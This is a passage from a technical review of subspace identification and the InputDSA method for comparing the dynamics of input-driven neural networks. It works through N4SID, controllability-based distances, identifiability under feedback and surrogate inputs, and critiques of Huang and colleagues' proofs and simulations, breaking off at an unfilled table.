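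$$\begin{pmatrix} y(t) \\ y(t+1) \\ y(t+2) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1(t) \\ h(t) \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ u(t) \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 3 × 2 matrix is the *observability matrix* $\Gamma$, whose rows are $C$, $CA$ and $CA^2$. Take away the contribution of the later input, and everything that the past can predict about the three outputs lies in a plane, because there are two state variables. Finding that plane amounts to finding the state. N4SID, an algorithm that Peter Van Overschee and Bart De Moor published in 1994, does it as follows:

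1. For each time $t$, stack the most recent outputs and inputs into one column of a matrix $P$ (the past). Stack the outputs from $t$ onwards into a column of $Y_f$ and the inputs from $t$ onwards into a column of $U_f$ (the future).
2. Remove the effect of the future inputs. Regress every row of $Y_f$ and of $P$ on the rows of $U_f$ and keep what is left over, $Y_f^{\perp}$ and $P^{\perp}$.
3. Project the future onto the past. Regress $Y_f^{\perp}$ on $P^{\perp}$ and apply the fitted weights to the original past, which gives $O = Y_f^{\perp}(P^{\perp})^{+}P$.
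4. Take the SVD, $O \approx LSR^\top$, and keep the $n$ largest singular values. Since $O$ is the product of $\Gamma$ and the sequence of states, set $\Gamma = LS^{1/2}$ and take the states to be the columns of $S^{1/2}R^\top$.
5. Regress each state on the previous state and input, as in DMDc. This gives $A$ and $B$, and the top rows of $\Gamma$ give $C$.

(The pseudocode that Huang and colleagues print leaves out the last factor $P$ in step 3. Without it, $O$ has no column for each moment, and step 4 can't produce a sequence of states.)

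In the example, the SVD finds two state variables, although the researcher recorded only one. Step 5 returns an $A$ with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, and a $B$ with one weight for each state variable. The estimated intrinsic dynamics now include the hidden unit's decay.

The windows have to be long enough, and *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* (2024) assumes that each one covers more time steps than the system has state variables. Long windows reduce the amount of usable data only slightly. A recording of 5,000 steps with past and future windows of 150 steps each still supplies about 4,700 columns.

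Projecting onto the past also removes measurement noise. Suppose a single unit keeps 0.9 of its activity at each time step, and the electrode adds white noise with the same variance as the signal. DMD estimates the 0.9 by dividing the covariance between successive measurements by the variance of a measurement. The noise doubles the variance but doesn't change the covariance, so the estimate drops to 0.45. Dividing the covariance two steps apart by the covariance one step apart gives $0.81/0.9 = 0.9$, because noise at different times is uncorrelated. *Subspace dynamic mode decomposition for stochastic Koopman analysis* (Takeishi, Kawahara and Yairi, 2017) uses the same principle to build subspace DMD, a method without inputs, and proves that it converges to the right eigenvalues when there is white noise in both the dynamics and the measurements, whereas plain DMD tolerates only noise in the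 dynamics.

For systems without input, subspace identification is similar to DSA's fitting step. *Unifying Theorems for Subspace Identification and Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Shin, Lu and Zavala, 2020) proves that subspace identification solves the same optimization problem as DMD on delay-embedded data when the rank of the fitted matrix is limited. The proof doesn't cover systems with inputs, where one must also decide whether the 0.8 belongs in $A$ or $B$.

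The recovered state is one of many equivalent versions. As Shin and colleagues note, multiplying the states by any invertible matrix $T$, and $\Gamma$ by its inverse, fits the outputs equally well. This turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$ and $B$ into $TB$. Splitting the singular values evenly in step 4 selects one version, which depends on the data. For instance, if a one-unit network receives an input four times as strong, the fitted $B$ is half as large, unless the researcher rescales the recordings first.

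### Nonlinear networks and multiplicative inputs

Huang and colleagues' method, SubspaceDMDc, runs N4SID on *lifted* measurements. Before step 1, it replaces the recorded activities with functions of them, such as polynomials, kernel functions, random features or the outputs of a neural network. Lifting is meant to make the dynamics close to linear in the new quantities, as with the Koopman operator. Without lifting, the method is ordinary N4SID. SubspaceDMDc extends subspace DMD to include the input.

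An input can spoil a lifting that worked without it. The two-unit network with $x_1(t+1) = 0.9\,x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t+1) = 0.5\,x_2(t) + x_1(t)^2$ became exactly linear once $z = x_1^2$ joined the state. If an input now adds $u(t)$ to the first unit, the new quantity follows

$$z(t+1) = \big(0.9\,x_1(t) + u(t)\big)^2 = 0.81\,z(t) + 1.8\,u(t)\,x_1(t) + u(t)^2.$$

The researcher can account for the square of the input by entering $u^2$ as another input, but no choice of $A$ and $B$ can reproduce the product $u\,x_1$. If the input is random and averages zero, the product acts as noise in the regression. If the input averages 0.5, the product adds a term of 0.9 to $A$, and the estimate of the intrinsic dynamics again depends on the input. An input to the second unit would not cause this problem, because the lifted state contains no nonlinear terms in $x_2$.

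Koopman theory explains what the linear fit approximates. Hold the input at a constant value, and the network becomes an autonomous system with its own Koopman operator. A driven network therefore has a whole family of operators, one for each constant input, which the review *Koopman operator theory* (2026) calls the Koopman control family. A finite model is exact only if one set of observables is self-contained under every member of the family. Even then, as *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning* (2024) explains, the general model has the form

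$$z(t+1) = \mathcal{A}(u(t))\,z(t),$$

which is linear in the lifted state but may depend on the input in any way. In the example, $z$ would be the list $(1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2)$. The additive model $Az + Bu$ is the special case in which the input changes only the entries that multiply the constant 1. Lifting can't remove the nonlinearity in the input as it does for the state, because an external input follows no fixed rule that an operator could describe.

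Some inputs multiply activity from the start. A neuromodulator, for example, may change how strongly neurons respond to one another without exciting any of them. Take a unit that follows

$$x(t+1) = \big(0.5 + 0.4\,u(t)\big)\,x(t) + w(t),$$

where $w$ is white noise and $u$ switches at random between $1$ and $-1$ at every step. The unit keeps either 0.9 or 0.1 of its activity, depending on the input. DMDc returns $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$: an input with no effect.

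Huang and colleagues list multiplicative input as a limitation of their method. A researcher who suspects it can add the product $u\,x$ to the regression, which here recovers the 0.5 and the 0.4. *Dynamic Mode Decomposition with Control Liouville Operators* (Rosenfeld and Kamalapurkar, 2021) treats the more general case $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$, where the input's effect may vary with the state, and estimates $f$ and $g$ separately. If the input stays constant throughout a trial, fitting a separate $A$ for each input value is simpler.

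### What the recording has to contain

Even when the additive model is right, the recording may not determine $A$ and $B$. Huang and colleagues give three standard conditions for identifying them: the input must vary enough, the state must move in every relevant direction, and the input must not be a linear function of the state.

An input varies enough, or is *persistently exciting*, if its delayed copies are all linearly independent. White noise meets this condition, but a constant input does not because its delayed copies are all the same. A sine wave has only two independent copies no matter how many delays are used, because each value is a linear combination of the two before it.

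If the input to the hidden unit in the earlier example is held at 1, the hidden unit settles at 5 and the recorded one at 10. A single unit that keeps 0.9 of its activity and receives the input directly also settles at 10, so the two circuits produce identical recordings after the initial transient. Many laboratory tasks are close to this case because a cue stays on for a whole trial. Researchers then have to rely on the transients, or on noise inside the circuit, to tell such circuits apart.

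The state also has to vary along every direction whose dynamics the researcher wants to estimate. If a group of neurons starts at rest and neither input nor noise ever reaches it, its activity stays at zero and its dynamics can't be estimated from the data. Two networks could differ completely in that group, or in hidden neurons that never influence the recorded ones, and still fit the data equally well. So a match between two fitted models shows similarity only in the dynamics that input or noise excited and the electrodes could detect.

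### Closed loops

The condition on feedback is the hardest to meet, because animals and artificial agents act on the surroundings that supply their input. Proctor and colleagues' first example is a closed loop in which a variable follows $x(t+1) = 1.5\,x(t) + u(t)$ and a controller sets $u(t) = -x(t)$. The variable would grow without limit if left alone, but the controller makes it halve at every step, so DMD estimates the coefficient as 0.5 instead of 1.5.

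Proctor and colleagues recover the true value, $a = 1.5$, but only by supplying the correct $B$ in advance. If $b$ is unknown, the data determine only the difference $a - b = 0.5$, and the pseudo-inverse gives the solution with the smallest norm, $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.25$. The unstable variable then looks strongly stable, and the input appears to push it in the wrong direction.

Exact feedback of this sort is rare. Huang and colleagues permit nonlinear feedback, provided that state and input aren't collinear. That is enough when there is no noise, but with noise, subspace identification can fail even though the input is far from collinear with the state. Consider

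$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,x(t) + e(t),$$

where $w$ is white noise inside the unit and $e$ is an independent fluctuation in the input, of the same variance. The researcher records $x$ and $u$ without error. DMDc returns the correct values, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$. The five steps of N4SID, with unlimited data, return 0.72 and 0.64 (after rescaling the recovered state to the units of $x$).

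The error arises because N4SID estimates $x(t)$ from past data, so the estimate misses the latest noise, $w(t-1)$. Through the feedback, the input already depends on that noise. The input is therefore correlated with the part of the state that the estimate missed, and this correlation distorts the regression's estimates of both $A$ and $B$ in step 5. Without feedback, the input would be uncorrelated with the missing part and the estimates would be right.

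DMDc can handle this kind of feedback but needs a recording of the network's whole state. SubspaceDMDc can handle hidden neurons, but only if the input doesn't respond to the network's noise. Recordings from behaving animals usually involve both hidden neurons and feedback. Huang and colleagues point to versions of subspace identification designed for closed loops, though SubspaceDMDc doesn't use them.

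Experimenters can also reduce the error by adding a signal to the input. If $e$ has three times the standard deviation of $w$, the estimates in the example improve to 0.88 and 0.95. Many trained networks in artificial agents have no internal noise, and without $w$ the bias vanishes. In a nonlinear network, however, whatever the linear fit fails to capture can have the same effect as $w$.

### Choosing the rank and the number of delays

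The user of SubspaceDMDc chooses the rank (the number of state variables kept in step 4), the number of delays and the lifting functions. Huang and colleagues choose the rank and the number of delays by fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest one step ahead. Since the state is hidden, they predict with a Kalman filter, which carries an estimate of the state forward using the fitted $A$ and $B$ and corrects it after each new measurement.

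They score the predictions in two ways. The mean absolute standardized error compares them with a forecast that simply repeats the last value:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |y(t) - \hat y(t)|}{\text{average of } |y(t) - y(t-1)|}.$$

A value below 1 means that the model beats repetition. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for complexity. In Huang and colleagues' version, for rank $r$ and $N$ predicted points,

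$$\mathrm{AIC} = \ln(\text{mean squared error}) + \frac{2(r^2+1)}{N}.$$

With 1,000 points, going from rank 10 to rank 20 raises the penalty by 0.6, so the larger model must reduce the squared error by 45 percent to justify the higher rank. With 5,000 points, the required reduction is 11 percent. The penalty includes the entries of $A$ but not those of $B$, so it is too small when there are many inputs.

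Both scores usually fall steeply as the rank grows and then level off. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the rank at this bend, then choosing a number of delays that gives a low MASE at that rank. A rank slightly above the true number of state variables often improves the estimate of $A$.

For their own simulations of 20-variable networks with two recorded variables, they instead chose the number of delays and the rank from the singular values of the estimated observability matrix. They added delays until the largest singular values stopped changing, and set the rank at the point where the values dropped off. They then used 150 delays and a rank of 20 for all four systems, the largest values that any of them required. When they varied these settings, comparisons of $B$ hardly changed, but comparisons of $A$ became poor if the rank was far too low. The fit takes longer than the comparison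 that follows it, but fitting 50 variables with 10,000 time points and 100 delays takes only about a minute on a laptop.

A fit can predict well and still divide the dynamics wrongly between $A$ and $B$. In Proctor and colleagues' closed loop, the wrong pair, $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.25$, predicts every held-out step without error, so its MASE is 0. The mistake would show only if someone disconnected the controller. The model predicts that the variable would then shrink to a quarter of its size at each step, but it would grow by half. When an experimenter can change the input, predictions for the changed input are therefore a better test of the fit than predictions for another stretch of the same recording.

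## A distance between two driven systems

Once SubspaceDMDc has fitted an $A$ and a $B$ to each of two networks, aligning the two $A$ matrices with one rotation and the two $B$ matrices with another would ignore which part of the dynamics the input drives. For example, suppose two networks have the same intrinsic dynamics, $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$, but one receives its input in unit 1, so $B_1 = (1,0)^\top$, and the other in unit 2, so $B_2 = (0,1)^\top$. A pulse of input takes more than six steps to halve in the first network and a single step in the second. With separate rotations, both distances are still 0, because the $A$ matrices are identical and a quarter turn carries $B_1$ onto $B_2$. InputDSA, the method of Huang and colleagues, can detect the difference because it uses the same rotation for both matrices.

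### Comparing responses to a pulse

Suppose a linear network is at rest and receives a pulse of size 1 on one input channel. One step later its state is the corresponding column of $B$, after another step it is that column of $AB$, then of $A^2B$, and so on. The *controllability matrix* puts these responses side by side:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^nB \end{pmatrix},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables. The network's response to any other input is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of its pulse responses. InputDSA looks for the rotation or reflection that brings the responses of the two networks closest together:

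$$D = \min_{C \in O(n)} \| C K_1 - K_2 \|_F^2.$$

$C$ appears only once here, whereas DSA has it on both sides of $A_1$. This makes the problem much easier. Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov, in *DSA*, the code for the original method, warn that its alignment has no closed-form solution and suggest trying different optimizer settings. For InputDSA, expanding the square gives

$$\| C K_1 - K_2 \|_F^2 = \|K_1\|_F^2 + \|K_2\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(C K_1 K_2^\top),$$

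and only the last term depends on $C$. If the SVD of $K_2K_1^\top$ is $USV^\top$, the best choice is $C^* = UV^\top$. This is ordinary Procrustes analysis applied to pulse responses instead of recorded states. It can't stop at a local minimum, and it takes about a millisecond where the iterative search takes about a second.

In the opening example, $C^*$ swaps the two units, so the responses to compare are $1, 0.9, 0.81$ and $1, 0.5, 0.25$. This gives $D = 0.4^2 + 0.56^2 \approx 0.47$.

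The distance requires the last block of $K$, $A^nB$. Huang and colleagues' definition of $K$ stops at $A^{n-1}B$, which is enough to determine which states the input can reach, but their distance formula also includes $A^nB$. Without that block, the $K$ of a one-unit network would contain only $b$, and the distance would not depend on $a$.

The strongest responses dominate the alignment. When Huang and colleagues tested it on matrices related by a known $C$, the comparison of intrinsic dynamics became biased by about 0.01 per matrix entry at around 30 state variables. They reduced the error by adding the blocks $A^\top B, (A^\top)^2B, \dots$ to $K$. This is valid because a rotation changes $A^\top$ in the same way as $A$. The error then stayed around 0.001 per entry up to at least 150 variables.

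High powers of $A$ can become very large if the fitted network is unstable. An eigenvalue of 1.1 in a 50-variable model contributes a factor of 117 to the last block. Huang and colleagues' algorithm stops adding powers once they become badly conditioned, but this doesn't correct a bad fit. In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, an unstable subspace fit gave joint distances above $10^6$.

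Strictly, $D$ isn't a metric because it is squared, so it can violate the triangle inequality. If three networks had responses of sizes 0, 1 and 2, $D$ would be 1 between each consecutive pair but 4 between the first and third. The square root of $D$ satisfies the inequality.

### How hard a state is to reach

The matrix $K$ comes from control theory, where engineers use it to find out whether an input can steer a system to any state they choose. Starting from rest, the state after $n+1$ steps is $x = K\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of inputs, most recent first. Every state is reachable if the rows of $K$ are linearly independent, or equivalently if the *controllability Gramian*

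$$W = KK^\top = \sum_{i=0}^{n} A^iB\,(A^iB)^\top$$

has an inverse. Many input sequences may lead to the same $x$. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $\mathbf{u} = K^\top W^{-1}x$, and its energy is

$$\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{u} = x^\top W^{-1} x.$$

Moving the state by one unit along an eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $w$ therefore takes an input energy of $1/w$, so directions with larger eigenvalues require less energy.

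Huang and colleagues instead write that directions with small eigenvalues are easier to control because they respond more to input. A two-unit example shows why this can't be right. Unit 1 keeps 0.9 of its activity at each time step and receives its own input with weight 1, while unit 2 keeps 0.5 and receives a separate input with weight 0.1. If the sum in $W$ runs over a long time, its eigenvalues are about 5.3 and 0.013. Bringing a unit to an activity of 1 then takes an energy of 0.19 for unit 1 and 75 for unit 2. The error doesn't affect $D$, which doesn't use these eigenvalues. In their own analysis of neural recordings, Huang and colleagues treat a larger Gramian as a sign of easier control, which agrees with the standard result.

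The Gramian is also their reason for allowing only rotations and reflections. A change of coordinates $y = Cx$ turns $W$ into $CWC^\top$. Whether a state is reachable survives any invertible $C$, but the eigenvalues of $W$ in general do not. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that they survive only if $C$ is orthogonal. For a single system this is too strong. If $W = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

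then $CWC^\top = W$, although $C$ stretches one axis and shrinks the other. What holds is that rotations and reflections are the only maps that preserve the eigenvalues of *every* Gramian, and a general-purpose distance needs a rule for every system.

This restriction is poorly suited to subspace identification, which recovers the state only up to an invertible map. When a stronger input halves the fitted $b$ of a one-unit network, as in the previous section, InputDSA gives a squared difference of $b^2/4$ between the input operators, even though the network has not changed.

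### Joint and separate scores

A single number for the whole system doesn't reveal whether two networks differ in their intrinsic dynamics or in the effect of input. Huang and colleagues therefore insert $C^*$ into two further formulas, the *state score* and the *input score*:

$$\|C^* A_1 C^{*\top} - A_2\|_F^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|C^* B_1 - B_2\|_F^2.$$

These scores are the *joint* versions, since both use the rotation that best aligns the pulse responses. In the *separate* versions, each score uses its own best rotation. The separate state score is the squared DSA distance between the fitted $A$ matrices, and computing it again requires the iterative search. With a single input channel, the separate input score compares only the lengths of $B_1$ and $B_2$, because a rotation can point a vector in any direction.

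The table gives all the scores for three pairs of two-unit networks. Unless otherwise noted, $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$ and the input enters unit 1 with weight 1.

| Difference between the networks | Joint distance $D$ | State, joint | Input, joint | State, separate | Input, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input enters unit 1 in one, unit 2 in the other | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input weight is 1 in one, 2 in the other | 2.47 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
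| Unit 2 keeps 0.5 in one, 0.2 in the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

When the input enters different units, the joint state score is 0.32 even though the intrinsic dynamics are identical. The rotation that aligns the inputs matches the slow unit of one network with the fast unit of the other. A positive joint state score can therefore mean that the input drives a different part of the same dynamics. The separate state score is better for testing whether the intrinsic dynamics agree.

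For their main simulation, Huang and colleagues reported the separate state score and the joint input score as the easiest to interpret, and added that the joint state score was very similar. This similarity won't hold in general. In the table's top row, both scores they chose are 0, so a researcher who looked only at those two would conclude that the networks were the same.

### When a distance of zero means equivalence

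In the table's bottom row, the joint distance is 0, although unit 2 decays at different rates in the two networks. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' lemma that $D = 0$ exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one system into the other.

The error is in one step of the proof. If $D = 0$, some orthogonal $C$ satisfies $CB_1 = B_2$ and $CA_1B_1 = A_2B_2$. Combining the two gives

$$(CA_1 - A_2C)\,B_1 = 0.$$

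Huang and colleagues conclude that the bracket is zero because the input matrix isn't. But a matrix can send a nonzero vector to zero without being zero itself. In the example, $C$ is the identity and

$$CA_1 - A_2C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $B_1 = (1,0)^\top$ to zero. The input never reaches unit 2, so no pulse response depends on how fast that unit decays. The extra blocks with $A^\top$ don't help here, because both matrices are symmetric.

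The lemma becomes true if the input can reach every state of one of the systems. To see why, write $K_1'$ for $K_1$ without its last block. When $D = 0$, every block satisfies $CA_1^iB_1 = A_2^iB_2$, so

$$CA_1K_1' = A_2CK_1'.$$

If the rows of $K_1'$ are linearly independent, we can cancel it from both sides, which leaves $CA_1 = A_2C$, as the lemma requires.

Random matrices almost always meet this condition, and fitted ones usually will too. The distance can still be misleadingly small when the input reaches part of the network only weakly. If the input in the example also enters unit 2, with a weight of 0.1, $D$ rises from 0 to at most 0.0013, while the intrinsic dynamics still differ by 0.09. Networks with strong internal noise are the most likely to cause this problem. Noise can move parts of the state that the input barely affects, so the fit recovers the dynamics of those parts in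 $A$, but they hardly contribute to $K$.

Unreachable directions also make the joint state score ambiguous. Suppose a three-unit network with $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5, 0.2)$ and input to unit 1 is compared with an exact copy of itself. Swapping units 2 and 3 leaves $K$ unchanged, so the swap is as good a choice of $C^*$ as the identity. The state score is 0 with the identity but 0.18 with the swap, and which $C^*$ a program returns depends on its SVD routine.

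The pseudocode in Huang and colleagues' appendix defines the joint distance in another way, as the minimum over $C$ of

$$\alpha\,\|CA_1C^\top - A_2\|_F + (1-\alpha)\,\|CB_1 - B_2\|_F$$

This formula leaves out an optional rotation of the inputs. With a weight $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, this version is zero only for equivalent systems, whether or not the input reaches every state. For the unit-2 example it gives 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Huang and colleagues present the alignment of $K$ as a fast way to solve this problem, but the two minimizations can give different rotations.

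### Inputs that do not correspond

So far the inputs of the two networks have come in the same order and units. A comparison of two brain regions may lack this correspondence, because each region receives a transformed version of whatever the researcher measured. Huang and colleagues allow a second orthogonal matrix, $C_u$, to rotate the inputs, and replace the input score with

$$\min_{C_u} \|CB_1C_u - B_2\|_F.$$

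If $C$ is also chosen to fit only the inputs, the result depends only on the singular values of $B_1$ and $B_2$, which measure how strongly the inputs drive the network along each of several perpendicular directions.

The extra freedom can hide a real difference. If one network responds strongly to odour and weakly to wind, and another does the reverse, a $C_u$ that exchanges the two inputs can make the networks look identical. When researchers know the inputs, as they do for trained networks, Huang and colleagues advise leaving $C_u$ out. When the inputs are at least aligned in time, they can match them to each other before fitting anything.

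They also state that two-sided Procrustes analysis solves the joint problem with $C_u$ in closed form. But the right-hand rotation in that solution can mix all the columns of $K$, including responses at different delays, whereas $C_u$ must mix the input channels in the same way at every delay. Without this restriction, a unit that keeps 0.9 of its activity and has an input weight of 1 would match a unit that keeps 0.5 and has an input weight of about 1.20, because their pulse responses, $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1.20, 0.60)$, have the same length.

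### Matching modes instead of rotating states

Researchers who want to ignore all invertible linear maps, and not only rotations, can compare eigenvalues, as Redman and colleagues did for systems without input. Huang and colleagues extend this idea to driven systems. If $A = V\Lambda V^{-1}$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, then in the coordinates $z = V^{-1}x$ each mode evolves on its own:

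$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_i z_i(t) + (V^{-1}B)_i\,u(t).$$

Row $i$ of $V^{-1}B$ holds the weights with which the inputs drive mode $i$. An invertible map turns $V$ into $CV$ and $B$ into $CB$, so $V^{-1}B$ stays the same. The distance pairs the modes of one system with those of the other, at a cost of

$$\alpha\,|\lambda_i - \mu_j|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|(V_1^{-1}B_1)_i - (V_2^{-1}B_2)_j\|^2$$

for each pair, and takes the cheapest complete pairing. It would detect the difference in unit 2 that the joint distance missed.

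The variant has serious problems, some of which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. An eigenvector has no natural phase, so they compare only the sizes of the rows of $V^{-1}B$. A mode driven by odour alone then looks the same as one driven equally strongly by wind alone. An eigenvector has no natural length either. Software usually sets it to 1, which removes the invariance that motivated the variant. If $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$ and $B = (1,1)^\top$, stretching the first axis by a factor of two leaves $A$ and its unit-length eigenvectors unchanged but changes the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$.

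The weights also become unstable when two eigenvectors are nearly parallel. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9-\delta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights are about $1/\delta$ and $-1/\delta$. An estimation error that changes $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.02 alters a single entry of $A$ by 0.01, but it halves the weights' magnitudes from about 100 to 50. Huang and colleagues found that the variant works reasonably well for small systems, and they recommend checking how well conditioned the fitted matrix is before using it.

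### A simulation with known answers

To test the main method, Huang and colleagues built four systems from two intrinsic matrices and two input matrices, one for each combination. A good state score should group the systems that share an $A$, and a good input score those that share a $B$. The systems follow

$$x(t+1) = A\big(x(t) + 0.1\,F\tanh x(t)\big) + B\big(u(t) + \tanh u(t)\big),$$

with 20 state variables and one input. The recording consists of only two of the variables, with a little measurement noise, over 5,000 time points. The entries of both $A$ matrices are random, but Huang and colleagues rescaled them so that the largest eigenvalue has a size of 0.92 in one and 0.82 in the other. They ran each system four times with fresh input and a new starting state, which gives 16 recordings to compare.

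They scored each set of distances by its silhouette. For every recording, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The silhouette score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. In a sample run the scores were:

| Fitting method | State | Input |
|---|---|---|
| DMD (as in DSA) | 0.60 | – |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| SubspaceDMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

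A score of 0.94 means that distances within a group were roughly 6 percent of those between groups, compared with about 40 percent for a score of 0.60. Huang and colleagues note that a score of 0.7 is compatible with perfect classification, so the higher state score may reflect clearer separation between groups more than better accuracy. The difference in the input score is qualitative, because with DMDc two recordings with the same $B$ were almost as far apart as two with different ones, as expected when unrecorded neurons distort the estimate of $B$.

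SubspaceDMDc also gave the best separation over 100 repetitions with new random matrices. Huang and colleagues then varied the size of the systems from 2 to 1,000 variables while still recording only two, with 20 repetitions per size. State scores fell for every method as the systems grew, though SubspaceDMDc still scored highest. SubspaceDMDc's input score remained reliable at all sizes, while DMDc's was never reliable.

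In a further test with three or five input channels instead of one, the state scores improved slightly and the input scores got worse, perhaps because $B$ has more entries to estimate from the same amount of data. When Huang and colleagues added noise to the hidden state, with a standard deviation of up to 5, the state score hardly changed and the input score declined gradually. This makes sense because noise moves the state in many directions, which makes $A$ easier to estimate, but it also reduces the input's share of the activity.

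The test is fair for hidden neurons but easy in other respects, because the nonlinearity in the state is very weak. The matrix $F$ applies it only to the two recorded variables, where the slope of $x + 0.1\tanh x$ always lies between 1 and 1.1. The results therefore support the method for nearly linear networks, but they don't show how it would perform on a network with several attractors, such as the flip-flop networks.

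All four systems also received the same kind of input, smoothed white noise. The simulation therefore doesn't include the case that motivated InputDSA, in which similar networks look different because their inputs differ. This may be why DMD did as well as it did, since a shared input biases all the estimates in the same direction.

The two input matrices differ in strength as well as direction. Huang and colleagues drew their entries from normal distributions with parameters of 0.5 and 2.0, so the entries of one are typically twice as large as those of the other if these numbers are variances, or four times as large if they are standard deviations. A method that measured only the overall strength of the input might therefore pass the test. DMDc did poorly even with this difference in strength, so the task isn't trivial, but matrices of equal strength would have been a stricter test.

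Finally, the systems had no influence on their own input. Feedback distorts the subspace estimates, so comparing the noisy closed-loop unit from the previous section with and without its feedback would give a state score of about 0.03 and an input score of about 0.13, even though the unit itself is the same in both cases.

### The noise floor

Estimation error alone makes the distance between two recordings of the same system positive, so a researcher needs to know how large a distance must be to indicate a difference between systems. Huang and colleagues suggest splitting one recording into two halves, fitting a model to each, and measuring the distance between the two models. This distance is the *noise floor*, and two systems separated by no more than this are indistinguishable on the available data.

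They checked the idea on the simulated systems by comparing the split-half distance with the distance between separate runs of systems that share the relevant matrix and the distance between systems that don't. With SubspaceDMDc, the split-half and same-matrix distances were similar, and both were far below the distance between different systems. DMDc passed this check for $A$ but failed it for $B$, where two halves of one recording were about as far apart as two different systems. A researcher with real data can't compute a silhouette score, because nobody knows the correct groups, but can still use the split-half comparison to detect this kind of failure.

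Each half contains only half the data, so its estimates are noisier and the floor is somewhat too high for comparisons between full recordings. The floor can also be too low, because the two halves share the same recorded neurons and usually the same kind of input. Any bias from hidden neurons, feedback or a particular input therefore tends to affect both halves equally and cancel. A distance above the floor rules out chance as the explanation, but it could still come from a difference in the inputs or in which neurons the electrodes recorded.

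## When the true inputs were not recorded

InputDSA needs a recording of the input, which most experiments don't have. An electrode array in motor cortex records nearby neurons, but not the signals arriving from the thalamus or other areas. Researchers can't tell from activity alone which part of it is intrinsic, so they need more information. They can use a stand-in for the input, compare repeated trials, make assumptions about what the input looks like, or perturb the circuit.

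### Surrogate inputs

A *surrogate input* is a measured variable, such as a stimulus count or a movement signal, used in place of the true input. Huang and colleagues tested imperfect inputs on the simulated systems with two intrinsic matrices and two input matrices. They corrupted the recorded input in ten ways, refitted the models, and correlated the resulting distances with those obtained from the true input. The corruptions included adding noise or a slow drift, smoothing the input, and setting a random fraction of it to zero. They measured the severity of each corruption by the signal-to-error ratio, which is the variance of the true input divided by the variance of the error.

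The correlations mostly stayed above 0.75 as this ratio fell towards 1, and declined slowly once it dropped below 1. Passing the input through 700 random fourth-order polynomials gave a similar pattern. The state distances were affected least, followed by the joint distances and then the input distances. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the delays, which bring in the input's history, and the limited rank, which discards noisy directions.

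However, the signal-to-error ratio is a poor guide to how much information a surrogate retains. The ratio is exactly 1 when the input is replaced with zeros, because the error is as large as the input, but it is also 1 when the input is doubled, which loses no information. In the most severe masking test, 98 percent of the input became zero and the ratio was 1.01. (Huang and colleagues define the ratio with variances, but the values they print match a ratio of standard deviations. The two definitions agree when the ratio is 1.) So some of the good results near 1 may come from cases with almost no input left, where the input can't have contributed much to the state distances.

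A second test used recurrent networks of 64 units that learned to move a simulated fingertip to random targets by activating four muscles. Huang and colleagues compared each network with itself at 20 points in training, over ten training runs. They tried the muscle commands, the fingertip's position and velocity, the target, and some combinations of these as surrogates for the true inputs. Commands and positions together gave input distances that correlated strongly with the true ones. This is an easy case, because the network's true input includes its last command and sensory information about the arm.

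They also tried random numbers between 0 and 1, and the state distances still correlated strongly with those obtained using the true input. Random numbers are unrelated to the state and to the real input, so a regression with enough data gives them no weight and returns the estimate it would give without any input. Correcting for the input therefore made little difference to the pattern of distances in this test. Huang and colleagues suggest that even a weakly correlated surrogate can make the comparison of intrinsic dynamics more robust, but this test isn't evidence for that, because random numbers did well too. They probably did well because the networks all performed the same task, so their inputs biased the estimates in similar ways. The reference distances also came from InputDSA (with the true input) and not from the networks' weights, so the test can't detect any bias that both sets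 of distances share, such as one from the arm's feedback.

### Stable rankings, biased estimates

A high correlation shows that the distances keep roughly the same pattern. It doesn't show that the estimates behind them are right, and with a noisy input they usually aren't. Suppose a researcher records $u$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma_{\epsilon\epsilon}$. For a one-unit network, Huang and colleagues derive

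$$\hat a = a + \frac{b\,\sigma_{xu}\,\sigma_{\epsilon\epsilon}}{\sigma_{xx}(\sigma_{uu}+\sigma_{\epsilon\epsilon}) - \sigma_{xu}^2}, \qquad \hat b = b\,\frac{\sigma_{xx}\sigma_{uu} - \sigma_{xu}^2}{\sigma_{xx}(\sigma_{uu}+\sigma_{\epsilon\epsilon}) - \sigma_{xu}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{xx}$ and $\sigma_{uu}$ are the variances of the state and the true input, and $\sigma_{xu}$ is their covariance. For the unit with $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and an input autocorrelation of 0.9, this gives:

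| Noise variance relative to the input's | $\hat a$ | $\hat b$ |
|---|---|---|
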